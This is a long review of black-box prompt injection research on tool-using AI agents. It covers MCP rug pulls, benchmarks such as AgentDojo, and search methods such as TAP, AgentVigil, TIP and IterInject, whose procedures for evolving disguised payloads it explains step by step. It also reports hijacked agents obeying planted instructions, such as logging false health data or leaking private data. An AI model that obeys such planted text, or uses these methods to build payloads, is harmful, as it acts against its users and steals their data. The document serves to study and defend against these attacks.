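# Black-Box Prompt Injection Attacks on Tool-Using AI Agents: Query Cost, Natural-Sounding Payloads and Success Against Defences

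## How text in a tool result can take control of an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An outsider puts instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools, which are functions that read email, search the web, book appointments, move money or run code. A planted instruction may then cause the model to send a private file to a stranger, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

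Most people who might attack such an agent cannot see its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. They can only plant text and see how the agent responds. An attack under these conditions is a black-box attack, and the planted text is the payload. The target agent is the agent under attack, including its tools and any defences its operator has installed.

### The agent loop

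*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that observes its environment, keeps state over several turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Most such systems run a loop called ReAct, which cycles through reasoning, action and observation.

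*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, illustrates the loop with an invented case. A user asks an assistant to book a chemistry session with a tutor. The assistant has two unrelated sets of tools, one for tutoring and one for health tracking.

1. The software around the model assembles an input: standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), a list of tools, and the user's request.
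2. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next, then names a tool and supplies its arguments, for instance the tutor and the hour.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the input.
4. The model processes the whole input again, now one result longer, and either calls another tool or writes its final answer.

In the normal run, the last tool result confirms the booking and the model tells the user. In the attacked run, the same confirmation also contains a payload, and the model next calls the health tracker to record a blood pressure of 118 over 76 and a resting heart rate of 64, which the user did not request. The attacker did not change the user's message, the system prompt or the model.

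Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose attack goals that do little damage, such as adding an unwanted health entry. A model may refuse to email a password because it has learned that emailing passwords is dangerous, so its refusal is weak evidence that it can ignore instructions found in data. A request to log a heart rate has no obvious danger to prompt a refusal. The researchers add that individually routine steps can combine to cause harm. For example, listing files, encrypting them and then deleting the originals amounts to ransomware. However, success at planting a health entry does not establish that the same payload could extract a password.

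### Why a model may obey text it was given as data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each step of the loop, a formatting rule called a chat template joins the system prompt, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only special markers in the sequence separate one kind of text from another. The architecture has no separate channel for data, so the booking confirmation passes through the same computation as the request to make the booking. The model's developers also trained it to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input.

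Developers do train models to rank the marked parts. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool results as information, not instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why this ranking fails. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool result) and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on that activity.

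They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With correct markers, the model's reasoning passages registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when they removed every marker, and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in markers that labelled it as user text. The pattern held for other roles and models. Text that reads like a user's message registers largely as user text even inside the markers for a tool result. On this account, the tutoring assistant logs a heart rate because a sentence in the confirmation is worded like something its user would write.

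Two further results bear on whether this internal confusion causes hijacking or merely accompanies it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest, but this is a correlation. The second result comes closer to a causal test. Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase payloads that imitate a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on closed commercial models.

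Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that resists a payload because it recognises the text as tool output and one that resists because the payload resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to new wording. Ye and colleagues believe current models rely mostly on the second kind. If they are right, an attacker who keeps rewording a payload has reason to expect that some version will work.

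### Injection and jailbreaking

The tutoring case is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, trace the idea to Greshake and colleagues (2023). In direct injection, the attacker types into the agent's input and tries to override the developer's system prompt. A student might do this to make the tutoring assistant reveal its hidden instructions.

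Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user is usually the adversary and wants content that the developer has trained the model to withhold. A student who coaxes a recipe for a dangerous compound out of the chemistry assistant has jailbroken it. Many search techniques work for both jailbreaking and prompt injection, and the boundary blurs when a jailbreaker's message imitates a system prompt, which Ye and colleagues also count as prompt injection. Still, training a model to refuse dangerous chemistry does not stop it from following an injected instruction to log a heart rate. Hofer and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent must make a specific function call with the correct arguments, perhaps after several intermediate steps, while a jailbreak only has to produce text.

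In indirect injection, neither the user nor the software that runs the agent is malicious. Ma and colleagues place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, because a hotel review or an email may come from anyone and the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it.

### The Model Context Protocol and tools that change

Agents increasingly use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool provider runs an MCP server. The user's application contains an MCP client, which fetches the server's list of tools, passes on the model's calls and returns the results. According to *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the client adds tool names and descriptions to the system prompt, and tool results go into the running context. A provider therefore writes directly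 into the model's input in both places.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) described the protocol as the de facto standard for connecting AI services. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released a new version in July. The protocol's specification lets the language model itself discover and call tools. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call.

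Suppose the student's assistant reaches the booking service through MCP. The student reviews the service once, approves it and uses it for months without trouble. Then the provider, or someone who has broken into the provider's server, starts adding a payload to the booking confirmations. Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Threats from Model Context Protocol*, call this a stealthy update. Only the tool's returned values change, while its name and description stay the same. Since the server receives every call, whoever controls it can also tailor each payload to the request.

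An older and broader term is "rug pull", which *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits to the security company Invariant Labs. *ETDI* (2025) defines it as a provider's malicious change to a tool after the user has approved it, and gives the example of a wallpaper application that later starts searching the user's documents for financial terms. In some versions the tool's description changes. Users may miss even this change, because current clients do not alert them to it, according to *MCP-38* (2026). The NSA cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

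The July version of MCP lets clients subscribe to notices of changes, which could help with altered descriptions. The notices offer little protection against a stealthy update, where the definition stays the same and the returned text is expected to differ between calls. In a March 2026 post on tool labels, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledged that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. It also warned that labels such as "read-only" are hints that an untrustworthy server can falsify, and that they do not make a model resist injection.

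A hostile provider can place a payload where an agent will read it, and so can someone who can edit a tutor's profile, send an email or post a review. Chu reviewed 116 papers and attributes every attack on the tool layer in them to trust granted to the wrong party. One person classified all the papers, so this is more an informed reading than a measured finding.

### What the attacker knows

Studies of prompt injection assume very different attackers, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was assumed. A white-box attacker has the most access, including the model's weights, and can compute gradients, which indicate how replacing a token would change the probability of the desired output. Anyone has this access to a model whose developer publishes the weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have it and must learn from queries, each of which tests one candidate payload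 on the target agent.

Some queries give the attacker more information than others. In the most informative case, the attacker sees the agent's replies and tool calls, even when the attack fails. If the tutoring assistant calls the health tracker but enters the wrong heart rate, the attacker knows that the payload almost worked and which part to fix. Participants in the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) could see the full conversation.

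Some experiments also show the attacker the target's written reasoning. Kurakin and colleagues measured how much this helps by running the same attacks with the reasoning visible and hidden. Their attacker model, the language model that writes and revises payloads, was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against a second copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, all 150 queries failed in 73% of scenarios when the reasoning was hidden and in 61% when it was visible. For the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 100% and 92%. For the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash, they were 11% and 9%, a difference of two scenarios in a hundred, which is too small to support a conclusion.

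Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker sees much less and learns only that a payload has succeeded. In their example, a payload redirects payments, and the attacker can count the money that arrives but has no record of failed attempts. The attacker also does not know which defence the agent runs. Whether the attacker gets even this much feedback depends on the goal of the attack. In the tutoring case, the false entry goes into the user's private health record, which a real outsider could not see, so an experimenter who reports success to the attacker supplies information that the attack itself would not provide.

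Finally, an attacker may get no feedback from the target. The attacker must then write a payload that works the first time or reuse one found by searching against another model, which researchers call transfer. The attacker in Shen and colleagues' study falls between these positions. It can query language models while preparing a payload, but it cannot see the victim's system prompt or earlier conversation. An attack is static if the attacker fixes the payload in advance, and adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to how the target and its defences behave. In most recent work, a language model conducts the search for a payload.

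Hofer and colleagues treat an attacker's knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the user's task. A single-task attacker knows the exact request and the data around it, such as the tutor's name and the hour of the lesson. A task-universal attacker knows only the kind of work the agent does and needs one payload that succeeds across many requests. Either attacker may or may not have access to the model's weights. For example, someone with a full copy of an open model may have no idea what its users will ask. Ma and colleagues take the universal case as the realistic one, because an attacker who plants a single review cannot choose which customers' agents will read it. Hofer and colleagues still assume that their attackers know the system's full design, including the format of its tool calls. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a security convention that a system should hold even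 against someone who knows how it works.

### AgentDojo

Much of the later evidence comes from a single test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings: a workplace with email, calendar and file storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has invented data, working tools and marked places where an attacker could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

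Each setting has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The workplace setting has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9. AgentDojo's first version therefore had 629 test cases, and Hofer and colleagues put the current number above 900. Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which lets the software put the payload where the agent will read it.

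When a run ends, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether money has left the account or an email has reached the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected using a language model to judge the outcome, because a payload that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo's 629 cases rest on only 27 attacker goals, so they amount to far fewer than 629 independent trials. The way people have used it is a more serious problem. Debenedetti and colleagues meant others to add new attacks to the framework, but Ma and colleagues observe that most evaluations of defences run only the fixed payloads that come with it. A defence can then score well by recognising those particular strings. Kurakin and colleagues report that static attacks of this kind had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Researchers still use AgentDojo's four settings,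 often with their own payloads. *AutoDojo* builds on them, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses all four to compare 13 models from six providers.

Kurakin and colleagues made a separate set of 100 scenarios, which includes the tutoring case and uses 249 tools from 53 domains. Their test looks only at the model's next turn after the payload and compares its tool call with the one the attacker wanted. The right tool is worth 0.4 points, and the arguments together are worth 0.6. A call to the health tracker with the correct blood pressure but the wrong heart rate scores 0.82 and counts as a failure, since success requires more than 0.99. The test is stricter than AgentDojo about the details of the call, but more lenient in that the agent has only one step to take.

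### Four families of defence

Published classifications of defences differ slightly. Kurakin and colleagues list further training, detection and system design. Ma and colleagues list filters, prompt-level schemes and system-level schemes, and divide training between the last two. Making training a separate category in Ma and colleagues' list gives four families of defence.

A filter checks incoming content, such as the booking confirmation, before the model processes it, and flags, removes or rewrites suspected injections. Prompt-level defences leave the content in place and mark or arrange the input to help the model tell instructions from data, for example by labelling the confirmation as untrusted or repeating the user's request after it.

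Trained defences further train the model on examples in which the right response is to ignore instructions found in data. Action-level defences check or restrict tool calls, whatever text the agent has read. One of these might block the call to the health tracker because booking a lesson requires no health tools. It can work without detecting the payload, but it depends on a clear account of what the user wanted, which is harder to write when the request is vague. Defences based on filters, prompts and training have since performed much worse against adaptive attackers than the original evaluations suggested.

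### How to read a success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the agent performs the attacker's action. Depending on the paper, a trial may be a single query or a whole scenario in which the attacker had hundreds of queries and needed only one to work. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes run several attacks on a case and count it as broken if any succeeds.

Kurakin and colleagues report the complement. Their attack resistance rate at k, written ARR@k, is the share of scenarios in which none of the first k queries succeeds:

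ARR@k = (scenarios in which the first k queries all fail) ÷ (all scenarios)

The ASR after k queries is then 100% minus ARR@k. ASR per query and ASR per scenario can differ widely. If each query had an independent 1% chance of success, 150 queries would all fail with probability 0.99^150, or about 22%, so the same agent would have an ASR of 1% per query and about 78% per scenario. Real queries are not independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from each one and some scenarios are harder than others, but comparing papers still requires first checking whether each one counts by query or by scenario.

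A low ASR can also mean that the agent never encountered the payload. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from resistance. In one condition with OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials. The agent encountered the payload in 18 of those trials, so it resisted in 13 of 18 (72%). Anthropic's Claude Haiku resisted in all 11 of its encounters, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial failure rate.

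Utility is the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completes. ASR means little without it, because an agent that never calls a tool has an ASR of zero but is useless. Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility with and without attacks. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent completes the user's task and causes none of the attacker's side effects. An assistant that books the chemistry lesson but also logs the heart rate therefore fails.

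## Experiments in which a language model searches for the payload

An attacker model usually searches by trial and revision. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, present a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests. They surveyed recent search methods and found the same loop in the strongest ones. The attacker model proposes a payload, the software plants it where the target agent will read it, the agent runs, and the outcome guides the next version. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the next version. Some breed variants from earlier payloads, some ask the attacker model to revise a payload based on what the agent did, and some retrain the attacker model.

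### One round of search

Suppose the attacker wants the tutoring assistant to log a false heart rate. The attacker model writes three payloads, A, B and C, and the software tests each one once on the assistant. A judge, which is another language model, scores each response from 1 to 10. In this example, with invented scores, A gets 1 because the assistant only books the lesson. B gets 5 because the assistant asks the student whether to record a heart rate. C gets 7 because the assistant calls the health tracker but doesn't enter the number the attacker wanted.

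The software drops A. It gives the attacker model B and C, along with their scores and the agent's responses, and requests two revisions of each. The revisions of B score 4 and 8, and the revisions of C score 6 and 9. The software then checks the simulated health record. The payload that scored 9 caused the agent to add the false entry, so the search has succeeded. The payload that scored 8 failed because the agent said it would record the reading but never called the tool. The search has used seven queries, plus calls to the attacker model and the judge.

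Graded scores matter because early payloads often all fail. If the software recorded only success or failure, it would have no basis for ranking C above A.

### What a successful search establishes

A successful search shows that, for the agent, task and goal tested, some text makes the agent do what the attacker wants in at least some runs. This refutes any claim that the agent reliably ignores instructions in data. A failed search is weaker evidence, because a longer search or a better attacker model might have found a working payload.

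Neither outcome measures how often real attackers succeed. The researchers put every payload where the agent will read it, give the searching model the result of each attempt, and choose which tasks and goals to count. A real attacker may have none of these advantages, and nobody knows how many people are trying. An ASR of 45% means that the attack succeeded in 45% of the test cases the researchers chose, and harder cases would lower it.

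### Tree search compared with gradients

Hofer and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search method that other researchers had developed for jailbreaking. TAP develops several lines of payloads at once, so that one poor idea does not use up the whole search. Here, each search started from three root nodes. In each round:

1. The attacker model wrote three new versions of every surviving payload.
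2. The software tested each version on the target agent, and the judge scored the agent's first response.
3. The software kept the eight payloads with the highest scores and discarded the rest.

The search ran for at most five rounds and stopped early if a payload's average score passed a threshold. The original TAP also discards candidates that drift off topic, but Hofer and colleagues left out this step because it did not help with injection. GPT-5 was the attacker and the smaller GPT-5-mini was the judge. After every attempt, the attacker received the score, the agent's full reply and its tool calls.

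The researchers chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four settings. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 80 pairs in total. They ran each search four times and tested every resulting payload six times, so each ASR on the full set is based on 1,920 trials. They used AgentDojo's own code to determine whether each trial succeeded.

The experiments also included a task-universal version, in which the attacker model writes reusable text to go before and after any goal. The software scores each candidate on 18 training pairs from three of the settings, not including travel.

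The comparison method was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method. GCG places 30 adjustable tokens around a plain statement of the attacker's goal. It then repeatedly swaps these tokens, using gradients to find replacements that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the goal. Each run took 800 steps and tried 256 candidates per step. The finished payloads contain long stretches of garbled text, while TAP produces readable sentences.

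On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, universal TAP had an ASR of 45.2% and universal GCG had 24.1%. When each search was given the exact task, the figures were 44.6% and 23.0%. A universal TAP run took about 2.4 hours on average, compared with 21.9 hours for GCG.

The universal figures are the fairer comparison because both methods could change only the text around the goal, whereas in the single-task version TAP could rewrite the whole payload. Surprisingly, universal payloads did as well as tailored ones. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over many tasks helps the method escape dead ends. It may also help that a score averaged over 18 tasks is a steadier guide than a score from one.

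TAP's lead varied between settings. On Slack, its single-task version succeeded about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for a plain instruction with no search. On the workplace tasks, plain instructions almost never worked, and universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

To find out what gradients contribute to GCG, Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradient-guided swaps with random ones and left the rest of the method unchanged. They tested this on Qwen3-4B in the Slack and workplace settings only. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random swaps and about 25% with gradient-guided ones, so the gradients gave no visible advantage. The researchers think small changes to a payload affect the outcome too erratically for gradients to be a useful guide.

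Access to the weights can still be useful. The random version used the model's own probabilities to decide which swaps to keep, and an attacker who has the weights can also run TAP. The experiment compares two search methods, and the one that writes sentences did better.

Against GPT-5, a frontier model at the time of the experiments, universal TAP had an ASR of 4.7% and single-task TAP 4.5%. GCG could not run on GPT-5 because the model's weights are not public, and GCG payloads made on open models succeeded against it less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 often asked a clarifying question before acting, even when the payload included an instruction not to, and this stopped the attack because nobody was there to answer. The payloads that did work tended to fit in with the user's task.

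These figures are per trial. Universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of task pairs, but its ASR against GPT-5 was zero on the travel tasks, which the search had never used.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge in these experiments gave credit for intent and partial progress, so an agent that said it would carry out the attacker's goal could score highly before it had done anything. Such scores give the search more information than a yes-or-no result, but agents do not always do what they say they will.

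Hofer and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with AgentDojo's checks. The judge never rejected a payload that worked, but only 52.3% of the attempts it passed on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5 were real successes. Its accuracy was 53.1% on Qwen3-4B and 85.9% on GPT-5. Accuracy was higher on GPT-5 largely because most attacks on that model fail, and the judge correctly rejected many of the failed attempts.

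Together, these percentages imply that the judge passed about 98% of the attempts on Qwen3-4B, although only about 51% had succeeded. On GPT-5 it passed about 20%, although only about 6% had succeeded. A judge that passes nearly every attempt is no use for choosing which payload to keep. Some of the excess may come from selection, because the search stops once the judge passes a payload.

The judge's mistakes probably lowered the published success rates, because a search can stop at a payload that does not work or use its remaining rounds revising one. They did not inflate the rates, which were computed by AgentDojo's code. Hofer and colleagues expect a better judge to make TAP substantially more effective. A low ASR may therefore be partly due to a poor judge as well as a robust agent.

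### The strength of the attacker model

Hofer and colleagues repeated every TAP experiment with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. They kept the judge and the other settings the same.

| TAP version and target | ASR with GPT-5-mini as attacker | ASR with GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task, Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Universal, Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Single-task, GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
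| Universal, GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

Using a stronger attacker model helped somewhat when the attacker knew the task, and much more when it had to write one payload for many tasks. Hofer and colleagues conclude that universal payloads take more skill to write, because the weaker model ends up with wording that suits only a few cases.

The table also shows that TAP's advantage over GCG depended on having a very capable model write the payloads. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP's 10.7% is less than half of universal GCG's 24.1%. The target was a 4-billion-parameter model, and the result might be different for an attacker who could afford only a model of similar size.

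The two attacker models differ in more than skill, because either may refuse to write a payload. Some refusals broke the required output format and left the search with an empty payload. Others followed the format but put the refusal where the payload should have been. In a few cases, the attacker model wrote a payload that warned the target agent about the attack.

The researchers changed the attacker model's instructions and had the judge give refusals the lowest scores. Among GPT-5-mini's unsuccessful searches, the share that ended with an empty payload or a refusal fell from about 47% to 23%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, so some of its advantage in the table may come from greater willingness to attempt the task. The experiment cannot separate this from skill.

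Wang, Xiang and colleagues used several 2026 models as attackers on AppWorld, a benchmark for personal assistants. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 each achieved an attack success rate of at least 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna reached only 29%, which the researchers attribute to its refusals.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also used these models as targets. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted better than the others, but attacks on them still succeeded in more than 20% of cases. This doesn't show that they are weaker than GPT-5, against which TAP succeeded less than 5% of the time, because the tasks and goals were different and they counted an attack as successful once the agent requested the harmful tool call, whether or not the call went through. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the GPT-5 figure as an upper limit on attack success against well-defended models.

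### AgentVigil: a collection of templates and a rule for choosing among them

TAP comes from research on jailbreaking. Another line of work borrows from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to find faults. A fuzzer picks an input from a pool of inputs called seeds, alters it, tests the altered version, and adds that version to the pool if the result is interesting. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) applied this procedure to direct prompt injection. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to indirect injection.

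AgentVigil assumes that the attacker learns only whether an attack worked. To get a graded score from these yes-or-no results, it tests each payload on many combinations of user task and attacker goal. The seeds are templates with blanks for details such as the task and the goal, so one template can be used in every test. A template's score combines the share of attacks that succeed with a bonus for succeeding where every earlier template had failed. The bonus keeps such a template in use even if it rarely works.

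To choose the next template to alter, AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1, which balances good scores against lack of testing. In its standard form, the rule picks the template with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried this template or its descendants, N is the total number of trials, and c sets how much weight to give to uncertainty. For an invented example, let c be 1 and N be 20. Template A has an average score of 0.60 after 12 trials, and template B has 0.40 after 2. Their values are 1.10 and 1.62, so the search picks B despite its lower score. If B still averages 0.40 after 12 trials, when N is 30, the values are 1.13 for A and 0.93 for B, and the search returns to A.

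Wang, Siu and colleagues say the selection is based on Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The tree records which template came from which. AgentVigil does not explore long sequences of moves as a game program would, because each test uses a lot of resources.

Once AgentVigil has picked a template, a helper model changes it in one of five ways, chosen at random. The helper can shorten the template, expand it, rephrase it, combine it with another, or write a new one in a similar style. The helper was GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Unlike TAP's attacker, it is not told what went wrong.

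AgentVigil's main experiment used 142 AgentDojo cases and an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentDojo's handcrafted payloads succeeded in 38% of cases. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded in 63% before any search, and ten rounds of search, each producing three new templates, raised this to 71%. Better starting templates therefore account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained, and the search accounts for 8.

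The 71% counts a case as broken if any template in the set succeeds, so it is not the success rate of one payload.

Wang, Siu and colleagues tested each part's contribution by removing it. When they started from the handcrafted payloads, progress stopped after about four rounds. When they chose templates at random, improvement was much slower. Both the collection and the selection rule seem to help, though the collection contributed more to the final figure.

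On a benchmark of web-browsing agents, with GPT-4o as the target, the success rate was 36% for the handcrafted payloads, 54% for the starting collection and 70% for the full search. The researchers describe another test as a real-world case, although it ran on a local copy of a shopping site. They planted a payload in a customer review, and it led the agent to a web address of their choice.

The o3-mini templates remained effective on new tasks. The five best broke 65% of 173 unseen AgentDojo cases, compared with 34% for the handcrafted payloads. But the search had found wording that suited o3-mini, and on some other models the templates did slightly worse than the handcrafted payloads. On the same unseen cases, they reached 19% on GPT-4o, compared with 25% for the handcrafted payloads, and 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 8%.

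### TIP: a payload that grows out of a normal tool response

Shen and colleagues designed Tree-structured Injection for Payloads (TIP) for the hostile tool provider described earlier, who changes a tool's output once users trust the tool. An MCP tool often returns structured data with named fields, such as "status" or "summary". TIP adds fields to this data or changes the text in existing ones.

TIP is a tree search like TAP, with several changes. The attacker model first reads the tool's description and predicts a normal response, then writes the payload as a continuation of it. This should help the payload blend in with the tool's normal output.

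The search also moves from large changes to small ones, which Shen and colleagues call a coarse-to-fine strategy. Each payload is tried with 20 different user requests, and its score is the share of trials that succeed. While the score is below 0.5, the attacker model may change both the field names and their contents. Once the score reaches 0.5, the model may change only the wording of the contents, so as to keep a promising structure.

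TIP also shows the attacker model only the payload's best-scoring ancestors, ordered from lowest score to highest, so that the model can work out which changes have helped. Shen and colleagues observed that scores under TAP peaked and then declined, while scores under TIP kept rising.

They tested both features by removing them. Without the feedback from ancestors, ASR fell from 95% to 73% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 61% on Llama 3.3 70B. Without the coarse-to-fine strategy, it fell further, to 38% and 45%.

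The experiments used four tools. With the weather and product tools, the attack succeeded if the agent recommended a phishing link to the user. With the booking and shipping tools, the agent had to extract private data and send it to the attacker. The attacker model was Qwen2.5-72B, and during the search it tested payloads on three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, InternLM2.5-7B and GLM4-9B. The final targets were two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3 models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. With no defence, TIP's ASR was between 95% and 100% for every combination of tool and target model. It kept part of this advantage when Shen and colleagues added defences.

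These rates are much higher than TAP's 45% on Qwen3-4B in AgentDojo, but the tests have little in common. Four tools are a narrow sample, and getting an agent to include a link in its answer may be easier than getting it to make a precise sequence of tool calls. The target models all date from 2024. Shen and colleagues also demonstrated the phishing attack on GPT-4o in a code editor on their own machine, which shows that the attack can work there but not how often.

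According to the abstract, TIP needs "an order of magnitude fewer queries" than earlier adaptive attacks. The paper supports this claim by comparing TIP with only two baselines, TAP and a set of fixed, handwritten payloads. The handwritten payloads involve no search, so the claim is based only on the comparison with TAP.

| Tool, no defence | TAP queries | TAP ASR | TIP queries | TIP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
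| Product | 2,580 | 91% | 100 | 100% |
| Weather | 2,480 | 90% | 80 | 100% |
| Booking | 2,580 | 0% | 20 | 100% |
| Shipping | 2,580 | 0% | 60 | 95% |

TIP used about 26 to 31 times fewer queries than TAP in the product and weather rows. Including the booking and shipping rows raises the top of that range to 129, but they should not count because TAP found nothing there, and 2,580 looks like the point at which its query budget ran out.

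Each candidate takes 20 queries to score, so TIP's first candidate on the booking tool, where it used 20 queries, was good enough. TAP's 2,580 queries correspond to 129 candidates. TIP stops when a payload succeeds in at least 90% of trials for phishing or 80% for data theft. Its query counts therefore show how many queries it needs to find a reliable payload. An attacker who needs only one success might stop much earlier with either method.

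The TAP baseline may also have been poorly adapted to structured data and multi-step goals, since it failed completely on two tools. Shen and colleagues describe their TAP as using only local feedback, whereas the attacker model in Hofer and colleagues' version kept the conversation history of its whole branch. TIP is probably more efficient on these tools, but it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain against a better-adapted TAP or against AgentVigil.

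### IterInject: using the reason for a failure

An agent that does not obey a payload may have recognised the attack and refused, or it may have ignored the text. These two failures call for different revisions to the payload, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the search in *IterInject* around this distinction.

After each attempt, a set of rules labels the result as success (3 points), partial success (2), detection (1) or no reaction (0). The benchmark's checks identify a success, and a search of the agent's reply for words such as "sorry" or "malicious" distinguishes detection from no reaction. The attacker model then receives the label, an explanation and the history of earlier attempts, and revises the payload.

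Keyword rules take little compute and give consistent results, but they can misclassify an ordinary reply. For example, if an agent apologises because the tutor has no free hours, the rules could label the reply as detecting an attack.

IterInject keeps a bank of seeds, each of which describes a way to disguise an instruction. Many come from a classification of attacks in a large public competition. When the search finishes with an attack goal, each seed it tried gains the average score of its attempts. A seed whose three attempts produce no reaction, partial success and full success gains (0 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 1.7 points, while a seed that works on the first attempt gains 3. Untried seeds gain the average of what the tried seeds gained, so that they don't fall to the bottom of the ranking. For the next goal, the search starts with the seeds that have the highest totals.

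The method also adds new seeds from time to time, based on the most common recent failure. If some attempts partly worked, the attacker model combines their best pieces. If the agent usually detected the payload, the attacker model looks for a better or different disguise.

Chen and colleagues tested four models on 510 AgentDojo cases and 248 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of harmful actions and data theft. They compared IterInject with each benchmark's fixed payloads and with AgentVigil.

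| Target model | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | AgentDojo: IterInject | InjecAgent: fixed | InjecAgent: AgentVigil | InjecAgent: IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 53.6% | 64.5% |

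On AgentDojo, the gains over fixed payloads are modest. IterInject succeeded 633 times across the four models, but 443 of these successes came from the initial fixed payloads, before any revision. The search succeeded in 190 of the 1,597 remaining cases, or about 12%, after 2.3 revisions on average.

On InjecAgent, the fixed payloads almost never worked, so nearly all of the successes came from the search. The attacker model may be one reason for the contrast with AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, on AgentDojo and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 on InjecAgent. Attacker strength mattered a lot for TAP, so the choice of model could have had a large effect here too, but they did not test it.

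The comparison with AgentVigil is less reliable. AgentVigil's code was not public, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version. On AgentDojo, their version started from the benchmark's handcrafted payload and lacked the large template collection that had produced most of the original's improvement. The budgets also differed. AgentVigil could test three new payload variants in each of seven rounds, while IterInject's published procedure allows up to seven rounds for each of ten disguises. All the results come from single runs, so the small differences in the table, such as those for GLM-5.1 on AgentDojo, could easily reverse if the experiments were repeated.

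A more informative test compared versions of IterInject on Qwen3.5-27B. For goals that required one harmful action, revising a plain instruction raised ASR from 0% to 18%. The disguises gave 24% without revision and 67% with it. Revision works much better when it starts from a promising payload, which agrees with the AgentVigil results.

The history of earlier attempts mattered most for data theft, where it raised ASR from 34% to 60%. In these attacks, the agent must first extract information and then send it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history shows the attacker model which of the two steps has already worked.

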